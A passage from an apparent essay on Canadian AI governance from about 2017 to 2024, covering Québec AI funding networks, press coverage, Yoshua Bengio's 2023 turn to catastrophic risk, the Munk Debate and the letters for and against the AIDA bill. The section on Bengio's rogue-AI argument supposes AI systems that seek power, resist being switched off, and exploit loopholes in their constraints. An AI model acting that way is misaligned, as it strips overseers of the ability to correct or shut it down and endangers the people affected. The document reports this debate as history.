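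The level determines the safeguards. From the second level up, an expert must review the system, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision. The directive did not cover national security systems, and the original version left out decisions about the government's own employees. People in AI ethics cared about such rules because of problems like those in immigration. *Northern Lights and Silicon Dreams*, a report on AI governance in Canada from 2011 to 2022, discusses the use of racially biased AI in Canada's immigration system and calls for better public consultation.

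### A network of 88 people

The sharpest criticism in these years was about who ran Canadian AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec*, Colleret and Gingras (2020) identified 88 people who, as of September 2019, sat on the boards of the province's main AI organisations or on committees that advised the Québec and federal governments. They linked any two people who sat on the same board or committee, with a stronger link if they shared several.

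Bengio had direct links to 77 of the others. The next most connected people, the businesswoman Hélène Desmarais and the McGill administrator Martha Crago, had 43 each. Colleret and Gingras, who study science and its history at the Université du Québec à Montréal, concluded that Bengio was the most influential person in Québec AI. They argued that he and a few others were advising governments on spending while helping to run the organisations that received the money.

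Colleret and Gingras's best example is the committee that Québec set up in May 2017 to advise it on AI. Pierre Boivin, who ran an investment company, co-chaired it with Guy Breton, then the head of the Université de Montréal. Two months later Boivin also became chairman of Mila's board. In 2018 the committee recommended C$80 million for Mila, C$15 million of which was to depend on the institute's progress. Six of the committee's members and observers held positions at Mila, including Bengio, an observer. Colleret and Gingras accept that none of this broke the law but see at least the appearance of a conflict of interest.

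Colleret and Gingras also argue that the public was paying for research that would mainly help business. Of the 20 researchers at Mila who received CIFAR chairs in 2018 and 2019, nine had a tie to a technology company such as Google, Facebook or Samsung. More than 25 companies were members of Mila, but in the year to March 2019 it received about C$14.5 million from governments and C$458,000 from industry sponsorships and research contracts combined.

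The links are well documented, though they do not measure influence directly. Anyone who joins several large committees will have many links, whether or not colleagues take their advice. Colleret and Gingras also say that organisations led in part by Bengio would control more than C$550 million of public money. About half of that was for Scale AI, the supply-chain consortium, where he was only one board member. The Québec government had already set aside C$100 million for AI in Montréal before it created the advisory committee. The committee's members probably had more influence over how to divide the money than over the decision to spend it.

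Other critics asked whether the money was well spent at all. IRIS (2021), a Montréal research institute on social and economic policy, questioned whether governments were acting responsibly by unreservedly embracing AI as an investment. Colleret and Gingras compared the enthusiasm with earlier fashions for biotechnology and nanotechnology, which had also attracted public money through exaggerated promises. Element AI, Bengio's start-up, gave them a fresh example. In September 2019, Québec's public pension fund and the provincial government had agreed to invest about C$132 million in the company, which had yet to bring a product to market. It sold for C$230 million in late 2020, after its backers had valued it at more than C$600 million.

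### How the newspapers kept the subject cool

A second group of critics, from the Shaping AI project comparing Canada with Britain, France and Germany, studied why so little of this became a public controversy. *Entraîner l'actualité*, by Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, draws on interviews with 14 journalists and 7,244 articles about AI published between 2012 and 2021 in *La Presse*, *Le Devoir*, the *Globe and Mail*, the *Toronto Star* and *Maclean's*. The researchers used software to count the people and organisations in the articles and to sort the text by topic.

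Business was the largest theme, with 2,526 articles about companies, investment and the economy. Another 2,010 articles covered possible uses of AI. Nearly 45% of the French-language articles appeared in the business pages, but the English-language data did not include each article's section. The number of articles peaked between 2017 and 2020, when the newspapers also covered disputes, including those over Sidewalk Labs, a Google sister company that wanted to build a neighbourhood full of sensors in Toronto, and Clearview AI, which sold facial recognition to the police.

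These disputes faded quickly. In *Freezing out*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) call AI in Canada a "cold controversy", a subject that could divide people but rarely does so in the news. By "freezing out" they mean the routine process that keeps it that way. A journalist with little time asks a well-known computer scientist to explain a difficult technology. The scientist describes what it could do, a company or minister adds the economic promise, and the story ends up supporting the industry without anyone having planned it.

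Counts of names in news coverage fit this account. In *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) report that Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles, about 5% of the articles in the collection. No researcher who specialises in critical studies of AI appeared more than 40 times. The project's researchers also found that journalists paid little attention to the public funding of AI.

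Dandurand and his colleagues were suspicious of responsible AI itself. They argued that ethics had become the main language for criticising AI in the press, and that this suited companies that preferred voluntary principles to laws. They cited the Montréal Declaration as an example of how ethics could calm criticism. Their argument fits the Declaration better than the federal directive, which bound departments but not private companies.

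Their study shows more clearly what the five publications printed than why they printed it. It leaves out television, radio and social media, and 14 interviews cannot establish how every newsroom worked. The press might also have been quiet because few Canadians were angry about AI, although the researchers point to livelier debates among academics and in policy circles. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes very similar findings in Britain, so Canada's reliance on public money does not seem necessary to explain the pattern.

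### How the institutes defended themselves

People at the institutes rarely answered these studies point by point, but they had a case, beginning with the public consultation. The Université de Montréal said that the Declaration's recommendations would have strong democratic legitimacy because citizens had helped to write them. Few technologies had received that much public discussion so early. But the consultation covered principles for using AI, while Colleret and Gingras were asking who decided how much to spend and who received the money.

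In January 2019 Valérie Pisano, who ran Mila, told *Le Devoir* that the first grants had let the institute flourish but were only start-up money and would not be enough. Colleret and Gingras saw this as what beneficiaries of public money always say. But there was real competition from American companies, which were spending far more.

The official answer on secrecy was weaker. Colleret and Gingras asked Québec's economy ministry for the financial reports of Scale AI and of IVADO Labs, a non-profit that helps companies use AI. The ministry had the reports but refused to release them, saying they contained strategic commercial information. Mila had at least filed its accounts with the federal corporate registry, so its critics knew how little industry was contributing.

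Some responsible-AI bodies mixed promotion with ethics. CIRANO (2022), a Montréal research centre, describes how Forum IA Québec promoted the province's AI sector at home and abroad while helping the government adopt AI ethically. OBVIA's promotional brochure included news of a reception that Element AI held for politicians at Québec's legislature in 2019, with an ice cream bar and a ping-pong tournament. Such coverage helps explain why outsiders doubted OBVIA's independence from the company, though it does not show that OBVIA's researchers softened their work for it.

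### Who was arguing with whom

Most critics of Canada's publicly funded AI institutes and their industrial partners also relied on public money in these years, so it is misleading to call these critics independent. Colleret and Gingras worked at a research centre supported by the Fonds de recherche du Québec, which also helped to produce the Montréal Declaration and funded OBVIA. The federal Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council gave a grant to the Canadian part of Shaping AI and administered the fund behind the Université de Montréal's large federal grant of 2016.

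The critics and the institutes quarrelled even though they shared a funder. They drew on different programmes, however, and the sums differed vastly. Most of the critics were sociologists, historians or specialists in communication and policy, while the institutes' leaders were computer scientists and administrators. Colleret and Gingras thought money was flowing to deep learning at the expense of other research, so professional rivalry may have played a part. The critics could attack the largest AI programme in the country without losing their own grants, which suggests that public funding protects some disagreement, especially when research councils award it by peer review.

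The two groups were also in contact. Brandusescu's interviewees for her critical study of AI funding included Yasmeen Hitti of Mila, an official from the City of Montréal and Petra Molnar, a lawyer who studies automated decisions in immigration. A more direct exchange came during the pandemic. In 2020 Mila proposed COVI, a phone app that would estimate each user's risk of having COVID-19 from their contacts. Allison Cohen and Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a critical reply. They asked how well the design served different groups of people and who would be accountable for it, but they also praised the Mila team's own analysis of the risks. The federal government chose another app.

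The dispute had very little to do with extinction. Colleret and Gingras wrote about opaque accounts, concentrated power and hype from promoters who they thought were overstating what AI could do. They do not mention Open Philanthropy's grant, but their tables cover only public money. The Shaping AI team was chiefly concerned with exploitation, discrimination and the influence of companies. *Sciences et dissonances*, by Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and colleagues, examines Canadian AI researchers' own views up to 2023. Even that study connects the public debate about existential danger with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

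Canadian newspaper readers could still have met the argument that AI might end the human race years before ChatGPT. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge found that the critical voice appearing most often in the newspapers was Stephen Hawking, the British physicist famous for that warning, with 71 mentions. Readers would have met the argument mostly as a foreign celebrity's opinion, and it did not lead Canadian researchers to take sides.

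Critical bridging, one of the four modes of engagement that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe, best fits the exchange over COVI, but that exchange was between a system's developers and an ethics group. The studies of Québec's network and of the press were closer to confrontation, though they relied more on documents and counts than on attacks on motives. CIFAR's separate programme for AI and society looks like compartmentalised coexistence between ethics and technical research. AI ethics and AI safety themselves had too little contact to assign their relationship to any of these modes with confidence. Bengio's place on the Declaration's committee shows that one person could take part in both, but the few people in Montréal working on catastrophic risk did not yet form a camp that others could join or oppose.

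The lack of conflict between AI ethics and AI safety in these years is weak evidence for the funding explanation, because the two fields had few occasions to compete. The period also makes any later quarrel over Bengio harder to interpret. By 2020 he was already the central figure in a dispute about money, influence and the promises of AI, and his critics had reasons to distrust him that were unrelated to his views on extinction or to the donors who shared them.

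## Yoshua Bengio's turn to catastrophic risk and how Canadians reacted, 2023–2024

Bengio changed his mind about catastrophic risk in the first half of 2023, when he was already the most prominent AI researcher in Canada. He explained his thinking at length on his website as it changed, so the shift can be dated fairly closely and its timing compared with the arrival of Open Philanthropy's money. Some of the Canadians who publicly disagreed with him worked at Mila, the institute he had founded.

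### How a distant worry became a near one

Bengio had known the arguments about losing control of AI for years. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from August 2023, he writes that he spent most of his career, which began in 1986, on what he saw as a pure pursuit of knowledge. When companies took up the neural networks he had worked on, he began to think about the technology's effects on society. This brought him to the Montréal Declaration and then to an international working group on responsible AI, which he led from 2020 to 2022. He thought rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons would be enough to keep AI on a good course.

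He also read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Bengio understood the argument but did not change his research. He believed human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and that nobody could design safety measures for systems so unlike the existing ones. He was glad some people studied AI safety and was content to leave it to them.

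OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio says he began by looking for its mistakes, and found them, though TIME describes his reaction as "visceral". Over the next month or two its command of language impressed him more and more. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was better at what he calls system 2 abilities, meaning deliberate reasoning. He had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked an ingredient for such reasoning, and had spent over two years on a method that might supply it. OpenAI had apparently made progress without that ingredient, mainly by using more computing power and data. If both approaches worked, human-level AI could be close. He cut his estimate of how far off it was to between 5 and 20 years.

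He gave that range 95% confidence in June and 90% in August, so the numbers are judgements rather than calculations. The direction of the change is much clearer than its size.

On 29 March 2023 Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause, as Mila announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that he was worried about disinformation, the concentration of power and companies abandoning open science under commercial pressure. His reasons at the time had little to do with extinction. He thought it technically wrong to suggest that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, and saw people with bad intentions as the likelier danger. He answered the objection that fears about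 AI were science fiction with examples of discrimination and of drones that can kill. He also distanced himself from much of the writing on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions made today.

Almost all of this could have come from someone who had helped write the Montréal Declaration. The post mentioned loss of control as a longer-term possibility worth studying. It became Bengio's main subject on 22 May, when *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (Bengio, 2023) set out how an AI system might come to threaten humanity. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that began, as quoted in Noema, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Bengio and Hinton both signed it.

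Between March and May he had read more of the safety literature and concluded that nobody knew how to make an autonomous AI system controllable. He also had a personal reason, his grandson, who was 20 months old that August and, he wrote, often in his thoughts. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that he had not taken the safety arguments seriously until he thought about his children's future. His later account that his views shifted gradually over the winter and spring could have been tidied up in hindsight, but it agrees with his post about the pause letter, which he wrote before he had settled his views.

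Hinton made a similar turn at about the same time, leaving Google in May 2023 after a decade there so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He warned about deliberate misuse, and Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* quotes him as finding it hard to see how anyone could keep the technology from bad actors. His other main argument was that computers can share knowledge much faster than brains can. Identical copies of a program can learn from different data and pool what they have learned almost at once, whereas people have to share knowledge through speech, which carries about 39 bits a second. A machine that learned as well as a human would therefore soon know far more than any human. Bengio used this argument in his essays, and Hinton commented on a draft of the one about rogue AI.

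### From capable systems to loss of control

In his May 2023 essay, which is structured almost like a proof, Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He then makes two assumptions. The first is that machines can in principle match human intelligence, because brains are themselves biological machines. The second is that a computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because of its memory, its speed and its ability to copy itself.

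Engineers already know how to use rewards to train systems that pursue goals. Together with the two assumptions, this means that once the principles behind superintelligence are known, someone could build a system that is more capable than people at every kind of thinking and pursues its own goals. Such a system could go rogue unless its goals reliably included human well-being, which nobody can yet guarantee.

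Bengio admits that his conclusion is only that someone *could*, but he gives several reasons why it might happen. The simplest is malice. If the recipe became public and computing power stayed cheap, one person who wanted to kill many others might be enough. It could also happen by accident. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and more control over one's surroundings, and impossible once someone has switched the system off. A system could therefore seek power and resist being shut down without anyone asking it to. It might also misread its instructions, as in Bengio's example of an AI that is told to fix climate change and designs a virus to reduce the number of humans. Competition between companies or armies would favour systems that act with less supervision, since these get more done.

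Bengio compares the problem to the law's difficulty with corporations. Society wants companies to provide useful things without doing harm, but it can only tell them to make profits within the law, and they find loopholes. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, published in July 2024, he states the problem more generally. Suppose people give an AI a goal *G* and a description *S* of what it must not do. If *G* is easy to reach while respecting every reasonable reading of *S*, nothing goes wrong. If it is hard, the system has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it will tend to find readings of *S* that keep to its wording but defeat its purpose. A more capable system would be better at finding them.

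To help people locate their disagreements, Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, broke the argument into four statements in June 2023 and asked readers to put a probability on each, assuming no new regulation:

- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a medium-sized company can afford.
- *B*: if so, someone will deliberately tell one to do something catastrophic.
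- *C*: if *A* is true, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: if *A* is true and either *B* or *C* happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The chance of catastrophe is then roughly

*P*(*A*) × [1 − (1 − *P*(*B*)) × (1 − *P*(*C*))] × (1 − *P*(*D*)).

The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one of *B* and *C* happens. Someone who gave *A* 50%, *B* 20%, *C* 50% and *D* 80% would arrive at 6%. Raising *D* to 95% lowers the result to 1.5%, so someone who trusts society's defences can accept most of Bengio's premises and still be fairly relaxed. The formula treats *B* and *C* as independent given *A*, which they probably aren't, because loose control over who can use such systems would make both more likely.

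Many sceptics object that numbers like these amount to Pascal's wager, which justifies any precaution against an imaginary infinite loss, however unlikely. Bengio replies that the probabilities are not tiny, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. He accepts that such guesses cannot settle policy by themselves. A stronger objection is that companies will not build machines they cannot control. He answers that firms have often profited from dangerous products while others bore the harm, and that one careless developer anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

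Bengio's preferred technical remedy in 2023 was AI that answers questions and has no goals, an idea he later developed as Scientist AI. He recognized that programmers could turn even a safer system into an agent by writing a simple program around it, as they had already done in rudimentary form with ChatGPT. His proposals therefore relied heavily on treaties, licences and limits on who may own the most powerful systems.

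### Ethics critics and industry sceptics

Sasha Luccioni, a Montréal researcher who had worked with Bengio at Mila, was among the first Canadians to object. She was by then at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for anyone to download. She told the American technology site Motherboard that the pause letter was "essentially misdirection", because it drew attention to hypothetical powers and harms of language models. She wanted companies to be open about their training data and their systems' abilities, and she wanted laws about where and when the systems could be used.

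Bengio had asked for transparency and regulation too, for much the same reasons. Their disagreement that spring was about tactics, specifically whether a letter about future systems would help or hinder rules for present ones.

Later in 2023, the American magazine *Noema* published an objection from inside Mila. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that focusing on extinction in a distant future may keep society from dealing with the harm AI does today. Blake Richards, who teaches at McGill and holds a federally funded CIFAR chair at Mila, wrote it with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, and Guillaume Lajoie, a Mila-affiliated mathematician at the Université de Montréal. They feared that talk of a rogue superintelligence would distract regulators, the public and other researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and an economy poorly prepared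 for AI. They also thought that work on these problems could unite people with different priorities and reduce the longer-term danger.

Bengio believed something close to that last claim when he signed the pause letter. But he had since come to see loss of control as a technical problem that regulating today's products would not solve, and that might arise within 5 to 20 years. Richards and colleagues have the better priorities if human-level AI is a century off, but if it is ten years off, a research programme that starts when the danger is obvious may come too late.

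Dhanya Sridhar, another machine-learning researcher at Mila, feared that the open letters would pull people, priorities and funding towards researchers worried about rogue AI, whose approach she considered too mathematical. Richards thought those researchers seemed uninterested in hearing other perspectives, such as the social-science one common in AI ethics. These complaints closely resemble the American ones, and they came from scientists at an institute that the federal and Québec governments were funding.

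Luccioni and the critics at Mila wanted more attention to AI's present harms, whereas sceptics in industry worried more that fear of extinction would lead to bad rules, slow innovation or stop companies from releasing their models openly. Industry was also divided. OODA Loop, an American publication on technology and security, summarises an article in which influential people at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI warn about extreme risks and close their models to outside scrutiny, while Meta does the opposite. Joelle Pineau, who had shared Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant with Bengio, was by then one of the leaders of AI research at Meta and was sceptical about extinction risk.

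Agüera y Arcas fits neither description neatly, because he worked for Google and defended priorities that people in AI ethics share. A person's employer is a poor guide to what they will argue, though readers may reasonably want to know who it is.

### Bengio's case for working on both

Bengio took the complaint about attention seriously and answered it several times. In the June FAQ he called it a very important point and referred readers to books on race and technology and on automated decisions about the poor. But he did not accept that anyone had to choose between addressing present harms and future risks. He wrote that nobody ignores future rises in sea level just because climate change is already causing droughts.

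The comparison is only partly convincing. Droughts and rising seas have the same cause, so cutting emissions helps with both. A biased hiring program and a superintelligence that resists being switched off have much less in common, and a grant for one may do nothing for the other. Bengio argues more convincingly that both problems require many of the same institutions. A government needs inspectors, access to the model, tests and the power to keep a product off the market, whether it is checking a system for discrimination or checking whether it could help someone make a weapon. He also regards bias and loss of control as versions of the same problem: companies train systems to pursue something other than what society wants.

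He claimed that the publicity about extinction was already helping, since politicians such as Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak had begun to talk about regulation, and recent bills tended to cover both kinds of harm. This argument addresses the worry about attention better than the worry about money, because a minister can mention discrimination and extinction in the same speech, but a research budget has to be divided between them.

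Bengio's proposal to restrict the most powerful systems to a few licensed organisations could also make those organisations even more powerful, which is one of the things AI ethics researchers most fear. Bengio shared this fear. He suggested international bodies that would serve no single company or country, and later proposed that governments require AI companies to put independent scientists and civil society representatives on their boards. Neither safeguard existed on any serious scale, so his critics were being asked to accept the restrictions and trust that the safeguards would follow.

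By July 2024 he sounded more impatient. People he did not name had asked him to stop talking about catastrophe, he wrote, because it would "suck all the air out of the room". He replied that people in a democracy can discuss climate change and child labour at the same time, and that he would have understood the request if they had shown that catastrophe was impossible. Both groups wanted governments to protect the public from AI companies, and their infighting mostly helped the companies' lobbyists.

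In November 2023 the British government asked Bengio to chair a review of the evidence on advanced AI, modelled loosely on the reports of the UN's climate panel. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated a panel to advise it, and more than 70 experts contributed. An interim edition appeared in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. It covered loss of control, malicious use, the concentration of power, and threats to privacy, human rights and copyright. It also recorded where the experts disagreed.

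A report of this kind covers both fields, which is easier than getting them to do research together, and its contributors could write their parts without changing their minds about each other's. Still, the report is hard to reconcile with the idea that Bengio had simply left one camp for the other. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the drafting of the Montréal Declaration, and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, had both commented on the draft of his rogue AI essay. The Québec observatory OBVIA listed the essay among its resources. People in separate camps don't usually read each other's drafts, though none of this means that they agreed with him.

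### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a series run by a Canadian charity, the Aurea Foundation, held a sold-out debate at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists the speakers. Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued that it does. Their opponents were Yann LeCun of Meta, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico.

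The fullest written account of the debate is *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), a LessWrong post by a writer who says he was on Bengio's side. By his summary, Bengio's two opponents agreed on little except their conclusion. LeCun accepted that machines could become more intelligent than people in the foreseeable future, but thought that engineers would keep them docile and that too much caution would stifle innovation. He put the danger on a par with that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Mitchell did not expect such machines any time soon. She called the fears science fiction and said they distracted from the real risks of existing AI. Although they were on the same team, LeCun made the industry sceptics' case, while Mitchell's was much closer to the ethics critics'.

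A month later Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a US Senate subcommittee that all three Turing Award winners had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human levels. So he and LeCun disagreed less about when such machines would arrive than about whether people could control them.

The audience's votes were as follows.

| Vote | AI poses an existential threat | It does not |
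|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After, as first announced | 61% | 39% |
| After, as later corrected | 64% | 36% |

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of three percentage points to LeCun and Mitchell, who won because the debate goes to the side that gains support. But the voting system broke down, and the organisers collected the final votes by email. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied, so the swing may mean nothing.

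Munk Debates (2023) puts it differently in a notice about an article in *The Hub*, a Canadian news site, saying that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. That doesn't follow from the votes, because people who switched in opposite directions would cancel out. At the start, 92% had said that they were open to persuasion. The safest conclusion is that nearly two-thirds of the voters in a Toronto concert hall thought AI an existential threat, both before and after hearing two well-known scientists deny it. People who buy tickets to such a debate are not typical Canadians, but by then Bengio's warnings were also reaching the general public. Three days earlier, Mannie (2023) had published a long interview with him on Global News, one of the country's main broadcasters.

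The post had put Bengio's estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 50%, and Bengio corrected von Wendt in the comments. He said the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. He added that he had occasionally read AI safety papers for about ten years but had only recently started to write about the subject.

### Whether the money came first

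That comment bears on the funding explanation because ten years of occasional reading means Bengio's interest began in about 2013, before both Open Philanthropy's grant and the 2017 Future of Life Institute conference that one acquaintance credited with changing his mind. The table shows what the main participants argued in 2023 and who was known to have paid them or funded their research by then.

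| Person | Position | Known funders and employers | Where the argument appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Loss of control is a serious risk, and present harms need work too | Federal and Québec governments, several technology companies, Open Philanthropy | Canada (his website and the Munk Debate) and the United States |
| Hinton | Misuse and loss of control are both serious risks | CIFAR, and Google until May 2023 | Britain and the United States |
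| Luccioni | The pause letter distracts from present harms | Hugging Face | United States |
| Richards and Lajoie | Fear of rogue AI distracts from more pressing risks | Their universities, and federal money through CIFAR and Mila | United States |
| LeCun | Engineers will keep AI under control | Meta | Canada (the Munk Debate) |
| Mitchell | Extinction is science fiction and a distraction | Santa Fe Institute | Canada (the Munk Debate) |
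| Tegmark | AI is an existential threat | MIT, and the Future of Life Institute, to which Elon Musk had given US$10 million | Canada (the Munk Debate) |

Bengio's laboratory received safety funding long before he became concerned about catastrophic risk, so the money explains little about his change of mind. Two years into Open Philanthropy's four-year grant, he read Russell's book and still regarded the danger as remote. He changed his mind more than a year after the grant ended. In 2023 he recalled having been content to leave AI safety to other people, even though the grant was paying his laboratory to work on it during those years. Most likely, the money supported students while he continued his own research.

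The Open Philanthropy grant could have influenced Bengio indirectly. David Krueger, the former student who reportedly pushed for safety work at Mila, commented on drafts of both the rogue AI essay and the August reflection. Having colleagues who already knew the safety literature must have helped Bengio enter the subject quickly, and Open Philanthropy had hoped for something like this when it made the grant. But the timing suggests that ChatGPT and GPT-4 prompted his turn, and so does Hinton's case. Hinton reached similar conclusions within the same few months, with no known grant for AI safety, and gave up a post at Google to talk about them.

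Pineau and Bengio, by contrast, drew on the same Open Philanthropy grant and had both received money from Google, but they ended up on opposite sides. Pineau worked for Meta, whose research leaders broadly shared her scepticism. Outsiders can't tell whether the company shaped her views or she was comfortable there because she already held them. Either way, in this small sample a person's employer predicts their position slightly better than their philanthropic funder does, though Hinton's employer didn't predict his position until the month he resigned.

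Public money did not produce agreement either, though Richards, Lajoie and Bengio all depended on it through the same institute. An advocate of the funding explanation can fairly answer that it is meant to predict separate communities, not opinions. Montréal did not have separate communities in 2023. Richards and Bengio disagreed in print about one of the most important questions in their field and went on working at Mila. Sridhar's fear that funding would shift towards safety research comes closest to the rivalry that the explanation describes, but it was about money that might move in future.

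Most of the dispute took place in the United States. An American non-profit wrote the pause letter, another wrote the extinction statement, and the Canadian critics published their replies in American outlets. Of the four speakers in Toronto, only one worked in Canada. The argument reached Montréal as soon as the letter came out, with publicly funded professors on both sides. This is roughly what we would expect if Canadians divide when Americans do.

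Canadian researchers did not divide by discipline over Bengio's warnings. The sociologists and policy researchers who had spent years criticising Mila's closeness to government and industry had good reason to join in the criticism, but the objections from Mila came from people who, like Bengio, build or study neural networks. Many of the critics in the United States had come from outside the laboratories or been pushed out of them, whereas those in Montréal were Bengio's colleagues, and several held public research posts of the kind he had helped bring to the city.

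## Who stood with whom on Canadian AI law and strategy, 2022–2026

Between 2022 and 2026, Canadians had to take positions on a proposed AI law and then on a national AI strategy. Researchers at Mila could disagree about extinction for years without acting on it, but with a bill before Parliament, people had to say whether they wanted it passed. Both times, the rights groups and academics concerned with AI's present harms chose different tactics from the people most worried about losing control of AI, but the two groups hardly ever argued with each other about extinction.

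### A law for "high-impact" systems

François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. Much of the bill concerned privacy, and the rest was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). AIDA would have set requirements for anyone developing or deploying "high-impact" AI systems, to reduce the risk of harm and biased output. It would also have prohibited making a system available if its use caused serious harm. An AI and Data Commissioner would have enforced the law under the innovation minister's authority.

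The bill left the cabinet to decide later, in regulations, which systems were high-impact. "Parliament is being asked to sign a blank cheque," Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, says in IT World Canada's *Canadian experts urge Parliament to pass AI law fast*. Business executives also disliked this gap, but because they feared that such a vague law would discourage companies from developing and using AI.

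The missing definition of "high-impact" mattered to both AI ethics and AI safety. A program that screens job applicants might count as high-impact because of the people it wrongly turns away, and a very capable general model might count because of what it could do if nobody could control it. Until the cabinet wrote the regulations, it was unclear how much AIDA would do about either risk.

On 14 March 2023, eight organisations and nine individuals asked the leaders of four opposition parties to vote against AIDA. Their letter, ICLMG's *Party leaders urged to vote against the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), calls regulation urgent but says this bill would do more harm than good. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG) is a coalition formed in 2002 to defend rights against Canada's anti-terrorism measures. The signatories objected that the government had not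 consulted the public, that the bill's enforcement was weak, and that AIDA would not apply to government institutions, including the security agencies. They thought this exemption would invite more abuses like the federal police's illegal use of Clearview AI's facial recognition.

The commissioner's independence was another problem, since the minister who would oversee the commissioner also promoted and subsidised the AI industry. The 2024 federal budget set aside C$5.1 million for the commissioner and C$2 billion to stimulate the industry, according to ICLMG's *Key stakeholders call for withdrawal of controversial AI legislation* (2024).

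Champagne promised a major rewrite on the first day of the House of Commons committee's study, and in late 2023 he published 38 pages of amendments, about as long as the original bill. By then, some witnesses had already testified about the earlier version, which was quite different. Committee members later discussed whether the systems that steer traffic on social media should count as high-impact, and whether a word like "deepfake" would soon become outdated. The bill died in January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended the session and all unfinished government bills.

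### The letters for and against AIDA

In April 2023, while the opposition was delaying the bill, Champagne called an emergency meeting in Montréal of his AI advisory council, which Bengio co-chaired. Four days later, on 18 April, a group of researchers and executives published a letter urging Parliament to pass AIDA before the summer. Mila had circulated the letter, and one of its executives wrote in an email asking for signatures that the minister was concerned and had "solicited the support" of the council. Hemmadi (2023) obtained the email from an unnamed source and reported it in *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa's proposed AI law*.

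Hemmadi counted 78 signatories, including Bengio, professors at the Université de Montréal and the University of Alberta, the heads of several technology companies, partners at a law firm, and executives from the Responsible AI Institute and ServiceNow. GuelphToday's *U of G prof joins call to regulate use of AI quickly* also names Graham Taylor, an engineering professor with a CIFAR chair. The email had also promised Hinton and the chief executives of National Bank and Cirque du Soleil, but none appeared on the final list. Mila's spokesman said that Hinton had withdrawn and that the organisers had decided on a short list of people from the AI sector.

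So an institute that relied heavily on public money gathered names in support of a government bill after the minister asked for help. Colleret and Gingras had complained about this sort of closeness three years earlier. But Scassa, a member of the council, read the letter and did not sign it.

Opposition grew over the following year. In September 2023 the *Joint letter of concern regarding the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023) from OpenMedia, an advocacy group for internet users, told Champagne that the bill failed to protect people's rights and freedoms. Two weeks after the amendments came out, 30 organisations and individuals asked the committee to separate AIDA from the privacy bill and start again with a public consultation. ICLMG's *Advocates urge full public consultation on controversial AI legislation* names them and includes their complaint that the government's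 process favoured "narrow industry interests". In April 2024 a larger group asked Champagne to withdraw AIDA, consult the public properly and bring back a better version.

| Letter | Main demand | Who signed | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, to opposition leaders | Vote against AIDA | 8 organisations and 9 individuals, mainly from civil liberties groups, digital-rights groups and universities | ICLMG relies on donations and takes no government money |
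| April 2023, to Parliament | Pass AIDA before the summer | 78 people from Mila, universities, technology companies and a law firm | Federal and Québec money for Mila, federal money for CIFAR chairs, and companies |
| Late 2023, to the House committee | Separate AIDA from the privacy bill, consult the public and redraft it | 12 organisations and 18 individuals, again mostly from rights groups and universities | ICLMG as above, and no known common funder |
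| April 2024, to the minister | Withdraw AIDA, consult the public and reintroduce it | 25 organisations and 34 individuals, including unions and business groups | ICLMG as above, and no known common funder |

The opponents were too varied to make up an AI ethics camp. In April 2024 they included Amnesty International, a teachers' federation and a public employees' union, but also a marketing association, a firearms group and the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank on the right. In their letter, published by ICLMG (2024), they say that their objections to the bill vary and that the failed consultation unites them.

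Several of the academics were familiar critics of Canadian AI. Fenwick McKelvey and Jonathan Roberge had studied how newspapers kept AI from becoming controversial, and Ana Brandusescu had traced the public money going to AI companies. Brandusescu and Roberge each signed two of the letters, and McKelvey signed three. Their reasons to distrust a bill from the innovation ministry predated ChatGPT and Bengio's later warnings about rogue AI.

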